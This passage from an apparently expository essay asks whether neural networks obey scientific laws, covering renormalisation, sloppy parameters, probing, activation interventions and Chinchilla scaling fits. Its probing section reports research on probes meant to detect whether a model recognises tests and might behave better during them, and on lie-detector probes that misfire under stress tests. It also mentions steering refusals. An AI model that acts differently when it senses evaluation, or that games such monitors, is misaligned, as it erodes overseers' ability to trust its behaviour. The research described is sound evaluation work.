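If K starts at 1, successive rounds give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After four rounds, neighbours in the new chain are magnets that were 16 places apart in the old one, and they hardly affect each other. The same thing happens in most materials that are not at a critical point, according to Hüttemann and colleagues, which is why theorems about independent parts also work for matter whose parts interact.

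Hüttemann and colleagues point out that universality in this sense covers only the exponents very close to a critical point, and that a little further away the microscopic details affect the results again. The critical temperature itself is not universal and differs between water and carbon dioxide.

Batterman and Rice (2014) nevertheless draw a general lesson from it in *Minimal Model Explanations*, arguing that a crude model can explain what real systems do if we can explain why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant. Their main example is a model in which imaginary particles hop around a hexagonal grid according to fixed rules. The model reproduces how the flow through a pipe varies from the middle to the walls, even though no real fluid is built like that. Marc Lange objects that the explanation comes simply from features the model and the fluid share. *Marc Lange on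 Minimal Model Explanations* answers that Batterman and Rice want to explain why one pattern turns up in so many different systems, while Lange is considering how a single system behaves.

Batterman and Rice ask why the shared features are necessary for the pattern, why the other details don't matter, and why such different systems have these features at all. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalisation cannot answer these questions by itself. The objection seems reasonable for the third question, since a method for discarding detail starts from systems that already have the features. But renormalisation does better on the second, which is the one researchers need to answer when they study very small networks to learn about large ones. A small network might resemble a large one by coincidence. To rule this out, researchers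 would have to show that the differences between the two don't matter, but trained networks have no agreed counterpart to the block procedure, partly because it isn't clear which units belong in a block.

### When a few combinations of parameters are enough

Many models outside physics have dozens of adjustable numbers and no obvious way to blur them. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found that these models can still be predictive because their predictions depend mostly on a few combinations of the numbers. They call these combinations "stiff" and the others "sloppy".

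One of the paper's examples is a particle on a line that, at every step, stays put or jumps up to three places left or right. Each of the seven possible moves has probability 1/7, so the average squared jump is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/7 = 4. A different particle could stay put or jump one or three places either way, each with probability 1/5. Its average squared jump is also (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. After one step, a crowd of the first kind is easy to tell from a crowd of the second, because no particle in the second has landed two places from the start. After 100 steps, both crowds form nearly the same bell curve, with a spread of √(4 × 100) = 20 places. By then the seven probabilities matter almost entirely through three combinations, which determine how fast particles appear or vanish, how fast the crowd drifts and how fast it spreads.

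Machta and colleagues measured this with the Fisher information matrix, a table that records how much a small change in the parameters would alter the probabilities of what one observes. In a model magnet with 13 parameters, two combinations of parameters stayed important as they coarsened the view. These were the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field. They also plotted results for models of radioactive decay, of signalling inside a cell, and of a neural network taken from an earlier study. In all of them, the importance of successive combinations fell by a roughly constant factor. The least important combination on the plot would take about ten billion times more data to determine than the most important.

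The list includes a neural network, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a law of networks. The Fisher matrix describes small changes around one set of parameter values, so the few combinations that matter in one trained network may differ from those that matter in another. Machta and colleagues also found no hierarchy in the hopping model after a single step, when the observer can see the effect of each probability. The details stop mattering only when the observer looks at collective results. This fits McIntyre's point about descriptions. It also means that a weight that hardly affects the average loss could still determine the network's answer to a particular question.

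Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tested more directly whether training makes a network's details irrelevant. They took a network of 500 units with fixed random connections and trained a layer of 10 units on top of it to predict the next values of simulated chaotic systems. They repeated this for 100 versions of the network, varying settings such as the strength of the input by up to 30 per cent. They then measured how much the trained layer's representation of the simulated system revealed about which version it came from, compared with the activity of the 500 units. A score of 0 means that the layer revealed as much as the 500 units did, and 1 means that it revealed nothing detectable. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, with half of the increase in roughly the first eight passes through the data.

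When they scrambled the targets so that there was no real task to learn, the score still rose to about 0.85, so some of the independence from detail does not come from learning the task. The experiment is small, and within each set of 100 versions the random connections were the same. The score also compares only how much each trained layer reveals about the simulated system, so two networks could score alike and still be arranged differently inside. Still, the experiment shows that training can make some results depend less on how the network was set up, even though it destroys the independence of the weights.

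### The case for local and partial laws

Many people who study complex subjects think successes like those of physics will remain rare. *Redefining Science*, a review in Perspectives on Psychological Science, attributes the shortage of laws in the social and behavioural sciences mainly to the complexity of what they study. Like Hayek, it rejects the excuse that these sciences are young. It describes an "extreme trade-off between generality and precision", in which basic theories cover many cases but make no exact predictions, while models precise enough to use apply only in one context.

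Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021), in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, explain where the trade-off comes from. In a complex subject, an effect has many causes, and the conditions that strengthen or weaken it differ from case to case. A theory that covers all the cases has to use broad, abstract terms, and many such theories are "only vaguely true". A precise theory has to focus on the immediate causes in a particular setting, which may not operate anywhere else. Work on neural networks has the same trade-off. The claim that more data usually helps applies to almost every network but can't be used to predict a number, whereas a curve fitted to one family of models gives numerical predictions that may be wrong for the next family.

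The trade-off between generality and precision is real, but its severity depends on the quantity. The exponent β has the same precise value across a whole class of fluids and magnets, while the critical temperature has to be measured for each substance. Comparing whole disciplines also risks circularity. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues include in their definition of complexity behaviour that does not reduce to the workings of the parts, so a subject may count as complex partly because nobody has yet found the variables that would make it simple.

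The philosopher Sandra Mitchell thinks the question of whether complex sciences have laws is badly posed. In *Complexity and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (2009), she declines to say either that social science has laws like those of physics or that it never could. She proposes to replace the usual conception of a law with a broader one that can show both what the two kinds of knowledge share and how they differ. Like Woodward, she treats the stability of a generalisation as a matter of degree, and she thinks explaining a particular case may take several partial models together. This lets a researcher report how stable a regularity is without first deciding whether to call it a law. But almost any regularity has some stability, so calling one "stable" is uninformative unless the researcher also says under which changes it holds.

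Nancy Cartwright goes further and doubts that even physics applies as widely as people suppose. In *Physics can't deal with reality's complexity* she argues that it governs only small, easily modelled parts of a "dappled" world, and that real problems call for a mixture of sciences and engineering. A physics that governed everything would have to explain the rate of inflation and the Protestant Reformation. But she is arguing against a single theory of everything that happens, and a law of neural networks could cover just one part of the world. Networks are in some ways well suited to such a law, since engineers build them and can shut out most outside influences. Their training data seems the least controlled part, because people wrote or photographed it for all sorts of reasons.

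### What a network would need

For the final loss L, say, to follow a simple law, it would have to depend on a short list of measurable quantities m₁ to m_k, apart from a small remainder r:

L = g(m₁, m₂, …, m_k) + r

The function g would have to be the same for every network of the stated kind, and researchers would have to be able to measure the quantities on the list without knowing L. Everything else about the network could affect only r. The other details might cancel because they are nearly independent, their effects might fade under some kind of coarse-graining, or L might be insensitive to them.

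Researchers can check this by training pairs of networks that match on every variable on the list but differ in details the law leaves out, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. If the losses agree closely, those details have little effect on the loss. If they don't, either the list lacks a variable or no short list would suffice, and researchers can't tell which from this experiment alone.

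A law about how a network responds to particular inputs would probably need some variables that are internal to the network, and changing them would have to change the output as the law predicts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) discusses a possible case, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, which is a much shorter description than a list of all its activations. But there was only weak evidence that this representation enabled the network to predict legal moves. The state of the board might accurately summarize what is happening inside the network even if it isn't the variable that the network's moves depend on.

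## Which variables go unobserved in a neural network, and does that leave only correlations?

Hayek thought that economists could never collect the facts their theories called for. Neural networks seem to be an exception. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers already know the equation by which the weights change and can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". If they are right, unobservable causes are no reason for researchers to settle for correlations. But a variable can go unobserved in more than one way, and recording all these numbers does not rule out every one.

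### Four senses of "unobserved"

Developers keep the weights of many leading models secret and often do not disclose the text they trained them on. Outsiders can question such a model and study its answers, but they cannot see its activations. Simon and colleagues' point therefore holds only for developers studying their own models and for anyone studying models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

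Even someone who has all of a model's weights cannot look at every one. Reading one weight a second without stopping, a person would need about 222 years to read the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. A computer can read them all, but someone has to tell it what to calculate from them.

A developer can open any document in the training data and still not know which properties of the whole collection matter. It is easy to count how often each word occurs, but much less clear how to measure, say, how much of a text follows from general rules and how much consists of isolated facts. Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", and one of their open problems is to find the few statistics from which models seem to learn.

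The variable that would explain a result may also be missing because nobody has constructed it yet. A complete record of a network's activations has no entry that marks a sentence as false, just as a list of a gas's molecules has no entry for temperature. Researchers hope that features will provide such variables, but Simon and colleagues count a precise definition of a feature among the open problems too.

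Scott Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes data problems from theory problems. In a data problem, the theory contains the right variables but the investigator lacks their values. In a theory problem, the theory omits a variable or does not specify how the variables connect, so more values of the listed variables will not help. Secret weights are a data problem, which publication would solve. Missing explanatory variables are a theory problem, which developers have as much as anyone else. Training data can present both problems, because outsiders lack the text and even developers who have it lack a list of what to measure. Researchers with a full set of activations are in much the same position as another investigator Scheall considers, who has observations but does not know what they mean for the theory. That investigator's predictions improve as each observation is matched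 to a variable.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what full access to a system achieves when the theory is missing. They used a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A separate team had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods.

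| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that belong to no particular game |
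| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A strong relation for a few transistors | None of the five examples shown has a direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms, with a roughly power-law spectrum, much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers, which are small stores of data, influence the accumulator; in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
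| Summarise all the transistors with six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both matches are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

None of these methods produced the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the part that carries it out (to add the contents of two registers, for example) and then fetches the next one. An "instruction" or a "register" involves many transistors at once, so neither appears in a list of transistor states. Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip but still lacked a theory to explain it.

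The experiment also shows that intervening on a part does not always reveal its function. Removing certain transistors stops Donkey Kong from starting but not the other games, yet it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, so that researchers could see which function each removal damaged.

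The chip has an excellent mechanistic explanation, so the methods clearly missed a mechanism that exists. Jonas and Kording add that testing a hypothesis about its structure would be fairly easy once somebody had thought of the right one. People designed the chip around registers and instructions, so the missing variables certainly existed. The comparison with networks is imperfect because nobody designed the inside of a trained network, and it may not contain such tidy variables.

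### How a missing variable misleads

Jonas and Kording think that the false link between transistors and brightness probably arose from differences between stages of the game, a common cause like the smoking behind both stained fingers and lung cancer. A small calculation shows what else can go wrong when a variable is missing. Suppose that

Y = X + 2Z

where X and Z each have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A researcher records X and Y and has never thought of Z. The best straight line for predicting Y from X has the slope

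Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

Half of this slope is due to X, and the rest is due to Z, which tends to be high when X is high. In a new dataset, the correlation between X and Z is −0.5, so the slope is 1 − 1 = 0 and X appears irrelevant. Yet Y still depends on X and Z exactly as before. In both cases, raising X by one unit without changing Z raises Y by 1.

More data from the first source would only make the estimated slope of 2 more precise. The usual check on fresh examples from that source wouldn't reveal a problem either, because Y has a variance of 7 there and the rule Y = 2X predicts it with an average squared error of 3. On the new data, the same rule has an average squared error of 7, while guessing zero every time would give an error of 3.

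*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* quotes Hayek on a related point. He wrote that we can call the dependence of one variable on another a law if everything else stays constant, but that in a complex system such a law is "valid only for one particular set of values" of the other variables. He thought that only the full set of equations held generally. In the example, the full set is one short equation, which holds for both sets of data. An unstable correlation is therefore poor evidence that a system has no laws, because the instability may come from a variable the researcher left out.

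Once the researcher includes Z, the calculation gives the right coefficients, 1 and 2, for either set of data. This works only if X and Z sometimes vary separately, because if they always moved together, no analysis of the records could separate their effects. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a collection of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on these texts cannot recover either one separately.

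### What probes pick up

A probe is a classifier, usually a simple one, trained to read a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, one can feed a language model many true and false statements, record the activations for each, and fit weights that separate the two groups. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the technique began with image classifiers, and researchers applied it to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. These early probes for truth failed on negated versions of the statements.

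A probe that works shows that the activations contain information correlated with the property it was trained to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists reasons why this may not mean much. The probe may respond to something that accompanies the property, such as a word's frequency rather than its part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise.

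*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a particularly clear case of a property that merely accompanies the intended one. Several researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, which matters because a model that can might behave better during tests. Their test prompts usually came from published benchmarks, often as multiple-choice questions, while their ordinary prompts were casual requests. Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose from its format and measured how often a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

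| Prompts | Correct answer | Probe trained the usual way | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts standing in for tests | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to the format, which is Z here. The second probe did far better, but it may rely on another shortcut. The casual "tests" were opening lines from one collection of dialogues and the user requests came from another, so the probe could have learned to tell the collections apart. Devbunova also tested only one model.

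Earlier work had reported that this "evaluation awareness", as measured by probes, follows a power law in model size from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. If those probes also responded to format, the power law could be accurate but describe how well models recognise the format of a test, so a good fit does not show that researchers have identified the variable correctly.

Probes meant to detect lies have similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of these probes respond to obedience, since honest answers in the training data are usually also the ones that follow the model's instructions. In their test, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 and tell the model to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, came in round brackets, and a false answer, 11, came in square ones. They scored each probe by how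 often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine earlier probes (counting two versions of one) scored between 0.03 and 0.39. These eight ranked the false answer higher more often than guessing would, as one would expect if they responded to obedience and the test had reversed its correlation with truth. The ninth scored 0.956 but got every comparison backwards in another test.

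Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included cases where the instructions called for a false answer. It passed this test perfectly, as expected, since they had built the training data for that purpose. More impressively, it scored 0.976 on statements that followed an instruction to play a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On the same test with a different model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes scored 0.171, even though it had done almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions. Some other variable, which nobody has identified yet, must have caused the low score.

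In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and tested them on data that differed more and more from the training data. On their scale, 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. For short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on the kind of data it was trained on, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 with less similar training data. For long answers, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training to use, scored 0.57 on all the short answers but was useless on the long ones.

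The sizes of these drops depend on how one decides whether an answer is correct, and they were often smaller when another language model did the grading. Probes trained afresh on each dataset could still do well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between the two had changed, much as the slope on X changed when the correlation with Z did.

Other probes still work fairly well when the model or its input changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. They still outperformed a classifier given only the text of the request. But on one set of prompts they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that sounded harmful but were not, so they responded partly to alarming language. In *Legible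 Failures* (2026), a probe for a certain kind of error outperformed the models' own confidence on all six models tested, by an average of 0.10, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. Such results are useful for monitoring, but a correlation can be stable only because none of the changes tested broke it.

### Changing the activations directly

Besides observing a network, researchers can stop it halfway through a calculation, replace some activations and let it continue. Joshi and colleagues explain what this adds using the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, we may conclude that refusal is decodable there. But an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the activations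 have some influence on it.

Relying on probes alone can lead a researcher to the wrong layers, because probes and interventions can give conflicting results in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on networks that process an image as a grid of patches and count the objects in it. In the last layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for patches containing objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from such patches, yet replacing their activations could change the answer.

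Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace part of the problem to the arithmetic of fitting a probe. A direction is a particular weighted combination of activations. If we choose directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each is

w = c/(σ² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the property, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. In ordinary regression λ is zero. Take a property with a variance of 1. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 and accounts for 25 per cent of the property's variance. Another direction hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. It accounts for only 1 per cent, but its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along it. Setting λ/n to 0.01 leaves the larger direction's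 weight at about 0.5 and cuts the other's to about 0.1.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts symbols produced by a simple random process. The right prediction is known exactly for any sequence and for any change to the network's estimate of the process's state. The ordinary probe read this estimate with about 42 times less error than a penalised one, but its error was about 110 times larger when they used each probe's directions to change the estimate. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so a shortage of data cannot explain the ordinary probe's failure.

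Emneby and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activations for one person's name and replaced the part along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone else, to see whether the predicted decade of birth would move towards the second person's. With the ordinary probe the error was 13.7, the same as with no change. The penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. They chose the penalty that worked best in interventions and used no separate test data, so these figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Even so, the ordinary probe was a worse guide to what the model used, although it predicted better.

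A smaller experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into candidate features, to decompose a truth probe's direction. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed up to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6 per cent. When they selected the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent versus 9 per cent.

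So anyone with a network's weights can go beyond correlations. People without the weights have less access, but they can still change the prompt and observe the effect on the answer.

However, interventions do not solve the theory problem. Joshi and colleagues warn that altering a model's refusals by changing a layer does not show that one has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change will work on new attempts to trick the model. They compare a researcher choosing tools to someone trying to tell apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them would not reveal the difference. A magnet would, but someone who had never thought of magnetism would have no reason to use one.

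### One score for many models

A model's test scores are still available when nobody outside the company can see its weights. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the scores of about 100 publicly available models to fit what they called observational scaling laws, without training any models themselves. They found that a few numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores across many tests. Within a family of related models, these numbers rise regularly with the computation used in training, but some families get more from the same computation than others. The researchers could use such fits and GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

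The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, goes further and gives each model a single number. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as approximately

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. All three come from fitting the formula to a large table of results. To take invented values, if a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and 27 per cent on one with a difficulty of 160. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It also makes C more than a relabelling of the scores, because one can estimate it from some benchmarks and use it to predict results on others.

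C is a latent variable, which researchers infer from a pattern of correlations instead of measuring directly. Those correlations do not by themselves show that capability causes models to pass tests. Psychologists have argued about the same inference for over a century, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that this pattern can arise without a general ability. For example, if each test depends equally on a random 500 of 1,000 unrelated small skills, any two tests will share about 250 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. An analysis of the scores would find a strong general factor even though the skills are independent.

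A single capability score for language models could arise in the same way, or because developers who spend more on training improve many separate skills at once. Either way, the score is a correlational account. It predicts well as long as developers keep making models in roughly the same way. If a company trained a model on questions very like those in one benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark would rise without the general improvement that C normally indicates.

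Ruan and colleagues' fits give each model family its own efficiency at turning computation into capability, which has to be estimated again for each new family. This number combines the effects of everything about the family's data, design and training methods that the fit leaves out, much of which the developer may never have published. To find out which omitted variable explains a difference between families, someone would have to train models that differ only in that variable.

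## Do scaling and training follow laws?

Researchers who train their own networks can change one thing at a time, and some of their measurements change in a regular way as a result. Simon and colleagues base their case for a theory of deep learning on such results.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

They call the theory "learning mechanics" and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

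1. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
3. A few measurable quantities, such as the loss, follow simple formulas.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate and the number of units in a layer) from the rest of training.
5. Networks that differ in design, data and task often behave alike.

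A very small network illustrates the first of these. It has one input x, one hidden unit and no nonlinear function, so its output is w₂w₁x. Suppose that the right answer is always sx. If the weights start equal and the training steps are very small, the product u = w₁w₂ changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When a linear network with two weights in sequence learns a relation of strength s between input and output, the product of its weights hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, the product reaches half of s after 1.04 units of time if s is 4, and after 3.45 units if s is 1. A wider linear network learns many such relations, and under suitable starting conditions it learns them one after another, the strongest first. Andrew Saxe and two colleagues worked this out in 2014. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated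 ones.

The same network obeys an exact law. The squares of the two weights change at the same rate, so w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever s is. Theorists have derived similar conserved quantities for nonlinear networks from symmetries. For example, doubling the weights into certain units and halving the weights out of them leaves the output unchanged. These laws hold exactly only for infinitely small training steps, so real training breaks them slightly. They also don't predict how low the loss will go, which is what most people want to know.

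Simon and colleagues look for laws about aggregates over many weights and examples, and do not expect to predict single weights. They concede that most aggregates follow no simple general law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. They would rather predict typical behavior accurately than give the worst-case guarantees of older learning theory, and they want every major claim to include numerical predictions that an experiment could contradict.

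Some critics object that able people have searched for a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that more researchers now study it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is close to the excuse that Hayek refused to accept from economists, that their field was young, but network researchers have a better claim to it because their experiments are quick and fairly cheap. Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is far off, but they point out that theories of small pieces of deep learning are already useful. Others object that the data needs a theory, rather than the learning, and Simon and colleagues answer that both do. None of these replies shows that the laws exist, so the case for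 them depends on the results.

### A formula for the loss

The best-known results are the scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation used. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined the first two in one formula:

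L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Hoffmann and colleagues think it should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model could remove.

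They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights or slightly more, and chose the five constants that fitted the final losses best. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

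410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, on a geometric average.

Developers mainly use the formula to decide how to divide a budget. The computation needed for training is roughly C = 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger network means less text. Adding 1 per cent to N and taking 1 per cent from D leaves C about the same. It lowers the second term by about α per cent and raises the third by about β per cent. The best division is the one at which these changes cancel:

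αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer should increase N and D in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger networks trained for fewer steps. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by extrapolating from the early part of unfinished training runs. GPT-3, an earlier large model, was trained on only one or two tokens per weight, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

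### A good total from doubtful parts

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for about 240 of the models by reading the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants. The table applies both sets of constants to a model of Chinchilla's size. For the original set, it uses the more precise values that they found in the original paper's source files.

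| Quantity | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would always remain (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Cost of limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Gain from doubling the weights | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

The two predictions differ by less than 3 per cent, but the two fits divide the loss differently among its sources. Under the original constants, Chinchilla had far too little data, whereas under the new ones, doubling either the data or the number of weights would have reduced the loss about equally, as expected when compute is divided well between them. A formula can therefore predict the total loss well even when its separate terms are wrong, so a good fit alone is not enough reason to treat E as the true unpredictability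 of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, so the errors looked small and the program stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published fit even less accurate. The early stop also made the constants look far too certain. The share of extra computation that should go into model size depends on the exponent β/(α + β), which the original paper gave as between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and found a range more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50, so the advice to scale model size and training data together still holds.

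Five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight did not fit the formula. Some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models that used similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five out of their main fit. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45, but their main criticisms hold with or without these models. Nobody had said in advance that the formula excluded models trained on so little data for their size, so this limit was added only after the formula failed on them.

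### What the constants depend on

The constants may change with the training text. DeepSeek's developers found that higher-quality text shifts the best balance towards larger networks and fewer tokens. A comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is weaker evidence. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best size of 40 billion weights on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another, but the first figure comes from the faulty fit and the second from a different method. With the new constants, the first collection gives about 72 billion, and the difference almost disappears.

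Scaling also depends on the model's design. Most language models write one token at a time, while diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and fill it in over several rounds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for both kinds, but the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more data when the compute budget was split optimally between model size and data. This resembles phase transitions in physics, where different materials can share critical exponents but have different critical temperatures.

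Even the rule of 20 tokens per weight depends on a near coincidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with the budget:

D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

The ratio stays nearly constant only because α and β are nearly equal. It falls by about 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in computation with the new constants, and rises by about 22 per cent with the original ones. Besiroglu and colleagues find that their data are compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per weight for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

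A harder test is to fit the formula to small models and predict large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this with the original Chinchilla data. The formula described the data well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller models, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in computation between the two groups grew. The choice of test may be biased, since the paper proposes a rival formula, but developers need the formula to extrapolate.

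*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a rule for predicting how a scaling law's constants respond to a change in the data. A transformation that loses no information, such as replacing each token with its own code number, should leave the law unchanged. One that loses information, such as adding noise, should change the law by an amount that depends on how much is lost. In experiments with noise added to time series, the rule recovered the exponents for data to within 3 per cent. If it holds more widely, researchers could replace part of the ceteris paribus clause with a calculation.

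### From loss to abilities

People seldom care about a model's loss. They want to know whether it can answer questions or write programs, and these abilities change much less regularly with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

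*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that in the other cases, some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse as models grow, and others get worse and then better. Scoring the task differently removes some but not all of this irregularity. The paper also reports a more encouraging result from 2025, that models with the same loss have similar abilities even when they differ in size, hyperparameters, design and tokenizer, but only if their training data are the same. This is a clear case of a ceteris paribus generalisation whose main condition researchers have stated.

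### Deriving an exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to calculate how fast the loss falls with more data, without fitting a curve to the losses of models trained on different amounts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The lowest possible loss for a reader who sees the last n tokens exceeds its final limit by roughly n^−γ.
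2. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−κ.
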